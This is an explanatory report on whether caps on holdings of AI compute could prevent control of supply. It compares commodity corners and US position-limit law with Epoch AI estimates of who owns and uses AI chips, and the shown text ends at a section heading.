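# Caps on concentrated holdings of AI compute and whether they prevent control of supply

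## Corners, position limits and who holds AI compute

AI compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. It comes from thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres, mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) but also rival designs from Google, Amazon and others. A cap on compute holdings limits how much of this power any one company or other actor may own, reserve or trade. It is meant to stop anyone from controlling enough of the supply to dictate prices or deny others access. Commodity regulators have pursued a similar aim for decades, mainly by limiting how many futures contracts a single trader may hold in goods such as wheat. Whether their experience applies to chips depends partly on how a trader corners a market.

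### How a corner works

A futures contract is a standard agreement, traded on an exchange, to buy or sell a fixed quantity of something on a future date at a price agreed now. The buyer is "long" and the seller is "short". A miller who will need wheat in December can buy December futures in June to fix the price, and a speculator with no wheat can sell them. Most traders close their contracts before the date arrives by making the opposite trade. A seller, for example, buys a contract back and is no longer obliged to deliver. Open interest is the number of contracts not yet closed.

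Contracts still open at expiry end in either delivery or cash settlement. In delivery, the seller hands over the goods at a named place. In cash settlement, no goods move, and one side pays the other the difference between the contract price and a published price, called the settlement index. The spot month is the period just before expiry, when delivery or final settlement takes place. This is the dangerous period because a seller without the goods has few days left to find them.

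Suppose one buyer holds contracts for 100 units of a metal at $10 each, and only 60 units can reach the delivery point by the deadline. The buyer insists on full delivery, so the sellers need to buy back contracts for the other 40 units. Only the buyer has contracts to sell. If the buyer asks $25 each, the sellers must pay it or default. If they pay, the buyer makes $15 on each of the 40 contracts, or $600. The buyer also has to take the 60 delivered units at $10 each, and reselling them at $7 would reduce the profit by $180, to $420.

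A corner is control of enough of a commodity, and of contracts for its delivery, to dictate the price to those who must deliver or buy. A squeeze is a price spike that occurs when those who must buy or deliver cannot find supply. It need not be planned, and a closed port can cause one.

Supply in real markets seldom stops dead at 60 units. Sellers can usually find a little more at a higher cost, and the economist Craig Pirrong (2007), in *Cornered*, modelled what a large trader does then. Let consumers at the delivery point pay a − bq for the commodity when q units are on sale there, and let the cost of supplying one more unit be c + dq. A trader who is long x contracts chooses a number of deliveries, Q, to make this sum as large as possible:

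Q(a − bQ) + (x − Q)(c + dQ)

The left-hand term is what the trader gets from reselling the delivered goods. The right-hand term is what the sellers pay to buy back the remaining contracts, at a price equal to the cost of delivering one more unit. The trader's best choice is Q = (a − c + dx) / 2(b + d). This is a squeeze if it exceeds the quantity a competitive market would supply, which happens when x > (a − c)/d.

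In an invented example where a is 100, c is 20, and b and d are both 1, a competitive market supplies 40 units at $60 each. Squeezing the market by demanding extra deliveries is profitable only for a trader with more than 80 contracts. A trader with 200 contracts does best to demand 70 units, which raises the cost of delivery to $90 a unit. The sellers buy back the other 130 contracts at $90 each, while the 70 delivered units flood the local market and sell for $30 each. The trader collects $13,800, compared with $12,000 at the competitive price. Traders call the loss on the unwanted goods "burying the corpse", and it is the main natural limit on corners.

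If supply tightens and c rises from 20 to 60, the threshold falls from 80 contracts to 40, and the trader with 50 contracts, who could not squeeze the market before, now can. A limit of 60 contracts would have been strict enough in the first case but too loose in the second. This matters for any cap written as a fixed number, because the size of position that gives a trader power over the market depends on how tight supply is when the contracts fall due.

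Two further results in Pirrong's model bear on compute. Squeezes occur even though the model assumes that everyone can see the large trader's position. Cash settlement does not remove the problem either. If the contract pays out against the spot price at the delivery point, a trader can buy there, push that price up and collect on the contracts.

### Position limits and holding caps

A position limit is a legal or exchange ceiling on the number of futures contracts one trader may hold. In the example with 60 units of metal, a limit of 50 contracts would mean that at least two buyers held the 100 contracts. Neither could demand more metal than existed. When the sellers needed to buy back 40 contracts, either buyer could supply all of them, so each would have a reason to undercut the other.

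The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) ties spot-month limits for physically delivered goods to an analysis of deliverable supply, the quantity that can reasonably be expected to be available for delivery at the contract's normal price. Limits are generally stricter in the spot month than earlier. For some contracts with large open interest, heavy daily trading and a liquid market in the underlying asset, an exchange may use an accountability level instead of a fixed limit. This is a position size above which the exchange may question a trader and order a reduction. Regulators also count the positions of related persons or firms as those of one holder, a practice called aggregation.

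The most important qualification is the hedge exemption, which lets a firm exceed a limit to offset a genuine commercial risk. Under the rules the CFTC describes, a firm may sell futures up to the total of its inventory, its fixed-price purchases and the next 12 months of expected production. A firm that consumes the commodity may buy futures to cover its fixed-price sales and 12 months of unfilled requirements. Exchanges set a ceiling on each exemption and sometimes withdraw exemptions in the last days of trading.

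The more of a commodity a firm owns or consumes, the larger the futures position it may hold. If the same rules governed compute, a cloud company could sell futures against its whole fleet of chips, and an AI developer could buy futures to cover a year's needs. The limits would mainly constrain speculators who neither own nor use chips. That makes sense if the aim is to curb speculation, but it would do little about a company whose power comes from the chips it holds.

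The relevant tool for limiting control of supply is a holding cap, a ceiling on the amount or share of a resource that one actor may own or control. Position limits on wheat futures are not holding caps, because a grain company may still store as much wheat as it can afford.

A cap on compute could count futures contracts on compute, reserved capacity, or owned chips, and the choice affects who exceeds it. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to rent an entire data centre called Colossus 1 from xAI, a rival developer that is now part of SpaceX. The deal also covers part of a second site and costs Anthropic up to $15 billion a year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an article by the research group Epoch AI. A cap on owned chips would count Colossus 1 against SpaceX, a cap on reserved capacity would count it against Anthropic, and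 a limit on futures positions would not count it at all, because the deal is a private rental agreement.

The harm a cap is meant to prevent matters as much as what it counts. A squeeze lasts for days or months and ends when contracts expire or new supply arrives. Lasting concentration means that a few actors control so much compute, for so long, that everyone else depends on their terms. Position limits address squeezes. A trader who corners the December contract must build a new position to corner the next one, and the limit applies each time. Caps on owned chips address concentration. Caps on reserved capacity could address either, depending on the length of the reservation. Booking every spare chip for a month can squeeze the market, while a ten-year lease on a data centre is close to ownership.

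High prices alone do not show that either harm has occurred. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year, and thought the most likely cause was OpenAI and Anthropic buying capacity as fast as they could to serve growing numbers of customers. That is ordinary scarcity, whereas a corner requires someone to take or withhold supply in order to raise the price.

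### How compute differs from wheat and copper

Compute is usually rented by the GPU-hour, the use of one AI chip for one hour. Unlike wheat, a GPU-hour cannot be stored and sold later, so any hour a chip sits idle is lost.

Because GPU-hours cannot be stored, a would-be cornerer cannot stockpile them and loses rent by withholding them. At $2 per GPU-hour, a little below the 2024 price of a one-year rental of Nvidia's H100 chip according to figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), leaving 100,000 chips idle for 30 days forgoes $144 million in rent. Sellers caught short also have no stockpile to draw on. High prices in a copper squeeze bring metal out of storage, but in a compute squeeze they can only divert hours from current users or speed up the installation of chips already waiting for it.

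Compute also differs from other commodities in how easily a trader can dispose of the surplus left after a corner, known as the "corpse". A speculator who takes delivery of unwanted GPU-hours has to find users immediately or lose their entire value, which is worse than selling surplus soybeans at a discount. An AI developer can use the hours on its own models. The difficulty of disposing of the surplus, which discourages corners in Pirrong's model, is therefore a weaker deterrent for the companies that want the most compute.

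Unlike hours of compute, chips can be stored, but they age. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model that a developer trained on it, though chips stay useful for other work after that. The computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, and the world's total stock roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, a company that held 25% of the world's compute and stopped buying would hold about 8% a year later. A hoard of copper keeps its market share much longer. A company can therefore maintain a large share of compute only if it keeps buying chips or controls who gets the new ones.

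Copper also trades at public prices on exchanges, whereas much compute is sold under private contracts that run for years. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, so it keeps older chips as it adds newer ones. Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?* reports that the biggest cloud companies had a backlog of $2.34 trillion in contracted future revenue at the end of June 2026, up from $816 billion a year earlier. According to the investment bank Jefferies, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 45–50% of Amazon's backlog, about 40% of Google's and 30–40% of Microsoft's. These totals include all cloud services, so they overstate the commitments to AI chips, but they show that the main customers have booked far ahead.

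Deliverable supply in a compute market is the uncommitted capacity that meets the buyer's needs, which is much less than the capacity of all the chips in the world. Chips differ in memory, data transfer speed and software stability, and a developer that has built its systems around one design may not be able to switch in a week. A trader with a small share of all compute could therefore hold a large share of what is available next month.

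### Who owns AI compute, and who uses it

Most of the world's AI compute belongs to hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data centre companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, the largest owner, has around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, with almost 4 million of them in TPUs, which Google designs itself.

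An H100-equivalent is a unit of compute equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI converts other chips to this unit by comparing their peak rates of 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's. Google's seventh-generation TPU has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of these TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

These figures are estimates, not counts from a register of chip owners. Nvidia tells investors that its biggest customers account for roughly half of its data centre revenue in recent years. Epoch AI divides that half among the hyperscalers using financial analysts' estimates, then compares the results with each company's capital spending. For example, analysts' figures implied that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2024. Epoch raised that share to about 13% for 2025, because keeping it constant would have meant that Nvidia's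 part of Meta's spending shrank during an AI building programme. Epoch assigns Google's and Amazon's custom chips to the companies that designed them, and rented chips to the cloud company rather than the developer renting them. It then runs many simulations with varied inputs to get a range around each estimate.

The finding that five companies own most AI compute looks reliable, because Nvidia's disclosures and the hyperscalers' custom chips both support it. The rise from 63% to 71% is less certain, because the earlier percentage depends on thin evidence about who bought Nvidia's chips before 2024. Nvidia also said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026, a sign that the five companies' share may be starting to fall.

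Ownership is even more lopsided by nationality. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate based on where chips ended up rather than who owns them. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

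The companies that use the most compute often do not own it. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimated how much compute five leading developers had available for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
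| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly parent company's fleet |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centres |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's reference estimate, which allows three months for installing newly sold chips, is that 16 million were operating at that time. On that basis, the five developers used a little under 40% of the world's supply. If installation takes six months, the operating total drops to about 12 million and their share rises to about half. The rest runs software such as recommendation systems for advertising and social media, smaller developers' models, and scientific programs.

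OpenAI's figure is the best supported of the large ones. The company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that to chips using the power needs of the models Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million from the power data. Anthropic's figure relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. Google DeepMind's and Meta's figures are difficult to estimate because a known fleet of chips has to be divided between the AI laboratory and the rest of the business. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges that the models involve some guesswork.

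Which companies a cap restricts depends on whether it counts chips owned or capacity reserved or used. Google would exceed a 20% cap on owned chips, for example, but OpenAI and Anthropic would not, because they own almost none. None of the five developers would have exceeded a 20% cap on reserved or used capacity at the end of 2025, since OpenAI, the largest by Epoch's median estimate, had about 11% of the operating total.

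These holdings are changing so quickly that estimates for the end of 2025 are already out of date. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* records that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, about half of Google's entire TPU stock at the end of 2025. Some of these may belong to other companies, because Broadcom had planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold, so a cap written in H100-equivalents would reflect the useful work a fleet can do less and less accurately.

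Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. In its May article, Epoch AI worked through a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. The case shows how concentration could build up among companies that rent their compute, which a cap on owned chips would not count. Epoch does not offer it as a forecast, and spending on that scale may prove impossible to finance.

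## Preventing corners in advance or punishing them afterwards

A regulator can stop traders from building positions large enough to corner a market, or it can allow large positions and punish traders who abuse them. US law does both. Supporters of position limits think large positions are dangerous whatever the trader intends. Critics, many of them economists or futures firms, say that limits obstruct honest trading and that the law should punish bad conduct instead. The dispute matters for compute because a holding cap, like a position limit, restricts companies that may never do any harm.

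### The case for limiting size

*Position Limits and the Hedge Exemption, Brief Legislative History* (Berkovitz, 2009), by the CFTC's then general counsel, traces US limits back to the First World War. In 1917 the government suspended trading in wheat futures, and the US Food Administration persuaded traders to accept a limit of 500,000 bushels on corn futures. Herbert Hoover, who ran the agency, later testified that there had been no manipulation under the corn limit and no serious interference with hedging. He thought that small speculators neutralised each other and that manipulation became possible only when one party controlled most of the trading. Grain merchants and exchanges answered that regulation would drive away the speculators hedgers needed to trade with, and both sides still make much the same arguments.

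Congress left limits out of the grain laws of 1921 and 1922, but two studies in 1926 revived the idea. The Grain Futures Administration attributed most of the erratic swings in wheat prices in early 1925 to heavy trading by a few professional speculators, five of whom had each traded more than two million bushels. It found no concerted attempt to manipulate the price. The Federal Trade Commission likewise concluded that a large enough trader could disturb a market without meaning to. If that is right, a law against deliberate manipulation will not cover some of the harm that large positions cause.

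The Commodity Exchange Act of 1936 adopted this reasoning. It declared that excessive speculation causing "sudden or unreasonable fluctuations" in prices was a burden on commerce, and told a new commission to set whatever limits it found necessary to "diminish, eliminate, or prevent" that burden. In December 1938 the commission set a limit of two million bushels for each grain, the threshold from the 1926 study. It did not first show that speculators had harmed any particular market. Berkovitz argues that the law allowed this, because a body required to prevent harm can act on its reasonable judgement before the harm occurs.

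Regulators have doubted the value of limits. In 1976 an advisory committee told the CFTC that they were of little use and that close monitoring of expiring contracts would work better. The agency's economists disagreed a year later, at least for markets where one large position could sway the price. The silver crisis of 1979–80 led the CFTC to require exchanges, in 1981, to set limits on every contract that had no federal one. The CFTC did not begin to let exchanges use accountability levels instead until 1992, and then only for some currency and interest-rate contracts.

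### The dispute over the word "necessary"

Grain and oil prices soared in 2007–08, and many politicians blamed speculators. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told the CFTC that it "shall" establish limits on physical commodities, "as appropriate", within 270 days for farm goods and 180 days for most others. Under the current text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§6a Excessive speculation*, the limits should prevent excessive speculation; deter manipulation, squeezes and corners; leave enough liquidity for hedgers; and protect price discovery. The same passage also requires the CFTC to follow the standards of the older paragraph, which refers to limits that the agency "finds are necessary".

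The CFTC took "shall" to mean that Congress had already decided that limits were necessary. Its first rule, due to take effect in October 2012, covered 28 contracts, according to *Position Limits, Hedging, and Excessive Speculation* (Peterson, 2014). Federal judge Robert Wilkins struck the rule down in 2012. *The ‘Necessity’ of New Position Limits in Agricultural Futures Markets* (Sanders and Irwin, 2014) explains that the CFTC had not first found that limits were necessary, as the law still required.

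The agency appealed, then dropped the appeal and went back to drafting. It made further proposals in 2013, 2016 and January 2020, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The CFTC adopted the final rule on 15 October 2020. *Derivatives Position Limits* (2021), a report by the law firm Sidley, counts this as the agency's fifth attempt. The rule took effect in March 2021 and covers 25 physically delivered contracts. Nine are farm contracts that already had federal limits, and the other 16 became subject to federal limits in January 2022.

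This time the CFTC included a finding of necessity for all 25 contracts. Global Compliance News reports that its grounds included the contracts' importance to the US economy. Importance is much easier to show than price distortion by speculators, and a contract can be important without any history of distortion. The finding supplies the step that Judge Wilkins said was missing, but it does little to persuade economists who doubt that speculators distort prices.

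Two of the five CFTC commissioners voted against the position limits rule (Mondaq, *CFTC Finalizes Rules on Position Limits*). One of them, former general counsel Dan M. Berkovitz, pointed out that the CFTC had imposed its 1981 requirement without examining each commodity individually (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Final Rule*).

Other supporters of limits think the rule is too weak. Better Markets, a Washington non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, presents limits as consumer protection. *Consumer Protection Position Limits* (Dumas, 2025), by the group's director of derivatives policy, argues that without limits large financial firms could hoard contracts, create artificial shortages and raise the price of fuel and food. Dumas also complains that the CFTC has not published the report on the limits' effects that the law requires. The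 criticism is fair, but without that report Better Markets cannot show that the limits work.

### How the CFTC calculates limits

In the spot month, the limit on a speculator's position may not exceed 25% of estimated deliverable supply. If sellers could deliver enough of a commodity at normal prices to fulfil 10,000 contracts, a speculator could hold at most 2,500. For natural gas, Dumas gives the limit as 2,000 contracts on each exchange.

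Critics and defenders disagree about whether 25% is too strict. Pirrong, whose model of corners appeared earlier, argued in a 2014 paper for two financial trade associations that one trader must control more than half of deliverable supply to complete a corner. In a draft review, economists at the CFTC replied that some of that supply is not really for sale. A gas utility has to heat its customers' homes, so it will keep its gas even when a squeeze makes selling attractive. The review was never the agency's official view. The agency declined to release it, but the chairman of the House Agriculture Committee published it in *Statement on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission Position Limits Literature Review* (Conaway, 2016).

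This can make a large difference. Suppose users in the example refuse to part with 6,000 of the 10,000 contracts' worth of supply. That leaves 4,000, so a speculator at the limit of 2,500 has a claim on more than 60% of what remains.

Outside the spot month, nobody has to deliver yet, and the CFTC bases limits on open interest. For major farm contracts such as wheat and corn, the limit is 10% of the first 50,000 contracts of open interest plus 2.5% of the rest. With open interest of 200,000 contracts, the calculation is:

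(10% × 50,000) + (2.5% × 150,000) = 5,000 + 3,750 = 8,750 contracts

As a market grows, the limit rises in contracts but falls as a share of the total.

| Open interest (contracts) | Limit (contracts) | Limit as share of open interest |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 10% |
| 200,000 | 8,750 | 4.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 28,750 | 2.9% |

This formula does not account for how much of the commodity exists. If speculation doubles open interest in wheat from 200,000 to 400,000 contracts, the formula gives a limit of 13,750 contracts, even though farmers have grown no more wheat. Only the spot-month limit, which applies when a corner would take place, depends on physical supply.

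### The case for penalties

The fullest argument for punishing corners instead of limiting positions comes from Pirrong (1994), in *Squeezes, Corpses, and the Anti-Manipulation Provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act*. He starts from a general theory of law enforcement, which holds that penalties after the fact work best under four conditions:

- The offence is easy to detect once it has happened.
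- The offender is rich enough to pay for the damage.
- The offender knows that the act is an offence.
- Trials cost little.

Burglars can often escape detection, so it makes sense to prevent burglary rather than rely on punishment. A junkyard owner may not know that chemicals are leaking into the groundwater, so the threat of a fine will not stop the leak.

Pirrong argues that corners meet all four conditions. The price at the delivery point jumps above prices elsewhere and above prices for later months, then collapses when the contract expires. Large quantities of goods are shipped to the delivery point before expiry and away from it afterwards. Only a wealthy trader can attempt a corner, and nobody carries one out by accident. Trials would be rare, because heavy penalties would deter most traders from attempting a corner.

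The penalty has to be large enough to make up for the cornerers who go unpunished. If a corner earns $5 million and courts convict one cornerer in five, the penalty must exceed $25 million to make corners unprofitable on average. When Pirrong wrote, the maximum criminal fine for a firm was $500,000, so an adequate deterrent had to come from damages.

Limits, by contrast, restrict every large speculator, including those who would never corner a market. Speculators take on price risk that farmers, refiners and other hedgers want to shed. If a limit stops the most willing speculator from taking more, hedgers must either keep the risk or pass it to someone who demands a higher reward. Limits also keep out some well-informed traders, whose buying and selling moves prices towards what supply and demand justify.

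Pirrong's other objection is that no regulator can know in advance how vulnerable a market will be, so a fixed limit will often be stricter than necessary and sometimes too loose, as in the earlier example. This objection is stronger against a permanent limit than against one that regulators revise often.

He is equally critical of emergency intervention, in which a regulator orders a trader to sell or imposes a settlement price during a suspected corner. The regulator has to act before the price collapse that would confirm the corner, so it may disrupt an honest market by mistake. Even when the intervention succeeds, the trader still makes roughly the profit a competitive market would have given. The trader therefore risks little by attempting a corner, whereas a large enough fine would turn the attempt into a loss.

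Pirrong's *Cornered* compares these policies in a model where one large speculator and many small speculators with a limited appetite for risk buy futures from hedgers. In a numerical version, capping the large speculator at half the position he would otherwise have chosen made corners rarer and milder. But it also lowered the combined welfare of everyone in the market, because he took on less of the hedgers' risk. Preventing squeezes at delivery without restricting his position raised welfare.

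The result depends on the large speculator being hard to replace. In the model, he is indifferent to risk and everyone else is averse to it. In a market with a dozen such speculators, capping each of them would hurt hedgers much less. The model is therefore a good argument against tight limits in markets where few traders can carry large risks, but a weaker one in busy markets such as corn.

It also casts doubt on public reporting of positions and self-policing by exchanges as alternatives to government limits. The squeezes in Pirrong's model need no concealment, so reporting might not prevent them, although the legal scholar Frank Easterbrook had stressed in 1986 how much a manipulator gains by concealing a position. Hedgers lose from corners in the model, but small speculators gain, because they earn more for bearing risk. Pirrong thinks this helps to explain why exchanges, whose members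 were largely small speculators and their brokers, were slow to adopt rules against corners.

Pirrong's case for penalties is about squeezes and does not extend easily to lasting concentration. A corner is easy to detect because the price collapses when the contract expires. A company that controlled most AI compute for years could keep prices high, with no expiry date to make them collapse. It might also have grown for ordinary commercial reasons, without believing it was doing anything wrong. At least two of the four conditions would then be in doubt. His argument about wheat is therefore compatible with a cap on owned chips.

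### Why manipulation is hard to prove

Penalties deter only if courts impose them. Under the law as Pirrong described it in 1994, a prosecutor alleging manipulation had to show that the price was artificial, that the accused had the power to make it artificial, and that they intended to do so. Two CFTC decisions in the early 1980s made all three very hard to prove.

*Indiana Farm Bureau* (1982) concerned corn futures that expired in July 1973. The futures price rose 30% on the last day of trading, and right afterwards corn for immediate sale cost 30% less than the final futures price. A corner should produce this pattern, but the commissioners did not accept it as proof of an artificial price. They wanted evidence about the underlying forces of supply and demand. In *Cox* (1983), the majority added that past prices do not limit what counts as a normal price.

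*Cox* also made it harder to show that the accused had power over the price. The majority treated almost all the wheat in the United States as deliverable in Chicago, including wheat that no sensible merchant would ship there. Under that definition, hardly anyone could control enough supply to corner the market. Pirrong replies that a cornerer needs only to make extra deliveries expensive, because sellers will then pay to get out of their contracts even while the country still has plenty of wheat.

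Both decisions also drew on a 1962 appeals court ruling to suggest that sellers who fail to prepare for delivery bring a squeeze on themselves. But in every successful corner, some sellers buy back their contracts because delivery would cost more, so if their failure to deliver excused the buyer, it would excuse every cornerer.

Intent may be the greatest obstacle to punishing corners afterwards. The Indiana Farm Bureau had bought its futures to hedge, and the chance to exploit a shortage came later. The commissioners saw nothing wrong with it seeking the best price it could get. Pirrong thinks they were wrong to focus on intent at the time of purchase, because the harm occurs at delivery. If only intent at purchase matters, the trader with 50 contracts in the earlier example has what Pirrong calls a "manipulation option" and could legally squeeze the market once supply tightened.

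In *Abrams*, a 1986 case about orange juice, the judge treated a price rise as evidence that the accused had simply judged the market well, although a corner would also have raised the price. In 1992 the legal scholar Jerry Markham called manipulation an "unprosecutable crime".

These cases badly weaken the argument for relying on penalties under the law as it then stood. Pirrong accepts this and wants Congress to ban the use of market power during the delivery period and let prosecutors prove it with statistical evidence of unusual prices and shipments. This would be much better than a vague ban on "manipulation". But courts would still have to decide what the price would have been without the accused's conduct, and each side could hire its own economists to argue the point.

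Pirrong also concedes that there was no surge in corners after these decisions, because preventive measures were still in place. This does little to reassure him, since he thinks prevention costs too much. A supporter of limits could take it as evidence that prevention works even when the courts do not. But the CFTC used limits, surveillance and better contract design at the same time, so surveillance or contract design may have prevented the corners instead.

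Limits can also make cases easier to bring. In April 2015 the CFTC sued Kraft Foods and Mondelēz, alleging that they had used large wheat futures positions to manipulate prices and gained about $5.4 million. It also charged them with exceeding position limits without a genuine need to hedge. The agency had to reconstruct what wheat prices should have been to prove manipulation, but it only had to count contracts and compare them with the companies' real needs to prove a breach of the limits. That comparison can still be contentious for a company that uses a lot of wheat.

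### What studies of speculation show

After 2008, debate shifted from corners to commodity index funds. These funds give investors exposure to commodities by buying futures in many goods at once. As each contract nears expiry, the fund sells it and buys a later one, which traders call rolling. The hedge fund manager Michael Masters argued that large inflows into these funds had pushed food and energy prices far above what supply and demand warranted.

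The futures industry denied in letters to the CFTC that large speculative positions distort prices. The draft that Conaway released examines these letters at length. The investment company BlackRock wrote that the agency had cited no modern study proving that such positions cause artificial prices or volatility. CME Group, which runs the Chicago futures exchanges, claimed that academics agreed almost unanimously that fundamental market conditions had driven prices.

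Sanders and Irwin had unusually good data for testing the claim about index funds. One large fund gave them its daily positions in 13 US farm markets over 1,176 trading days, from October 2007 to May 2012. Most earlier studies had used weekly totals for all index traders or left out swaps, which are private contracts that can mimic futures. The fund's holdings across all its markets grew from under $4 billion to about $12 billion. In 2011 it held an average of 2.7% of open interest in each farm market.

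If the fund's buying pushed prices up, its purchases should have coincided with price rises or come just before them. Sanders and Irwin found a statistically significant same-day correlation in only two markets, feeder cattle and lean hogs, and both were tiny, at about 0.06. They found no significant next-day correlation in any market. Prices behaved no differently after the fund bought or sold than after days when it did neither. Sanders and Irwin also could not predict returns from the fund's earlier purchases, even over periods as long as 240 trading days.

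Rolling had a small effect, but in the opposite direction to what critics feared. The day after the fund sold an expiring contract and bought a later one, the price of the expiring contract tended to rise by 0.026% relative to the later one. One possible reason is that other traders knew when the fund would roll and came to the market ready to buy. Sanders and Irwin concluded that new limits on speculation in farm futures were unnecessary. In a letter to the CFTC, they said that such evidence failed the "first hurdle" of the legal test.

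The CFTC economists' draft called this one of the best studies of its kind but objected that it examined only rolling. That objection is mistaken, because most of the study's tests concern the fund's outright purchases and sales. The draft also notes, more persuasively, that the farm markets already had federal limits. The study therefore cannot show how traders would behave without them.

The fund also stayed well within the limits the CFTC later adopted. Its average corn position in 2011 was 22,495 contracts, or 1.6% of open interest. That implies a market of about 1.4 million contracts, for which today's formula would set a limit of about 39,000. The study is good evidence that a fund of this size did not move farm prices, but it provides little evidence about positions large enough to breach the limits.

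The evidence on this index fund is even less informative about corners. A cornerer holds contracts into the delivery period and demands the goods, whereas index funds avoid delivery, and this one usually rolled its positions into later contracts around the middle of the month before. Checking whether such funds raise prices is a reasonable way to test Masters's theory, but finding no effect in any market would not show that a corner is impossible in any of them.

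Studies of other markets have not settled the wider question either. According to the draft, research that tests whether speculators' positions predict later prices tends to find no harm. Research on whether different prices move together tends to find some harm, but it cannot separate speculation from causes such as a recession. The draft considers the most impressive work to be that of two economists, James Hamilton and Jing Cynthia Wu. They found signs that financial investors had affected the crude oil market around the 2008 crisis by reducing the reward for bearing price risk, which can raise futures prices somewhat while making it cheaper for producers to hedge. Hamilton and Wu found no such effect in farm markets. According to the draft, none of the best papers showed a large and lasting rise in prices.

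The CFTC economists called the evidence inconclusive and rejected both sides' claims to have won the argument. They were more confident that very large positions make manipulation easier and that traders had used them to manipulate markets. That supports limits as a defence against corners, but it does not show that speculators caused the 2007–08 price rises.

### What limits cost hedgers

If limits burden honest businesses, hedging should become more expensive or impossible for them. The trade associations' letter included a paper by the energy economist Philip Verleger, who feared that limits would remove the buyers to whom oil and gas companies sell futures. The CFTC economists found no evidence for this. They noted that funds under separate control would have separate limits, and that investors shut out of one fund could buy through another.

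Pirrong also made two more specific complaints about the hedge exemption. First, the CFTC's proposed list of genuine hedges left out one available to owners of empty grain silos, who can protect a silo's earning power by buying wheat for delivery in one month and selling it for delivery in a later one. Second, businesses that hedge one product with futures in another had to meet a test requiring a correlation of at least 0.8 between the two prices, and he said the agency offered no evidence for that figure. The draft acknowledged that silo owners could hedge in this way and that the 0.8 threshold was very high. A compute company could have the same trouble with the correlation test if it used one type of chip and the only available futures covered another.

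The economists doubted that many firms would need these exemptions outside the spot month. The proposed corn limit was 53,500 contracts of 5,000 bushels each, or 267.5 million bushels (the draft gives a tenth of this, apparently because of an arithmetic error). This limit was more than 130 times the 1938 grain limit, and few silo owners have that much empty space. In the spot month, CME's limits were already below 25% of deliverable supply for all 19 CME commodities in the proposal. A federal limit looser than the exchange's adds little cost for hedgers and provides little extra protection.

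Nobody has properly measured the cost of position limits. Pirrong suggested checking past trading to see how often the proposed limits would have stopped a speculator when no disturbance followed. According to the draft's response, this work would be difficult, the results hard to interpret and much of the data confidential. The draft also reports finding few convincing studies of how position limits affect prices. Both sides therefore rely mainly on theory to compare costs with benefits.

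Pirrong and the CFTC economists disagree less about the spot month than their rhetoric suggests. In 1994 Pirrong thought even narrow delivery-month limits were unlikely to be efficient, but his 2014 paper accepted that the danger of corners could, in principle, justify them. The CFTC economists conceded that he would be largely right about earlier months if corners were the only concern. They defended limits in those months by pointing to other dangers, such as a huge trader selling in a panic or influencing prices long before delivery, as the hedge fund Amaranth may have done in natural gas in 2006.

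The strongest case for position limits therefore covers only the short period when sellers must deliver and cannot easily find more supply. The same reasoning could support a temporary cap on how much compute one buyer may reserve for the coming month. Supporters of a permanent cap on a company's chips could not rely on it and would need separate evidence that lasting concentration does harm.

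## Proposals to limit how much compute one actor may hold

Most limits that governments and researchers have proposed for AI compute would not stop one company from owning most of the world's supply. They restrict how large a single computation may be, how many chips factories may produce, or where companies may install them. The US government came closest to capping holdings in January 2025, when it set chip quotas for most countries and for some companies within them, but it abandoned the rule four months later.

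### Limits on training runs and chip production

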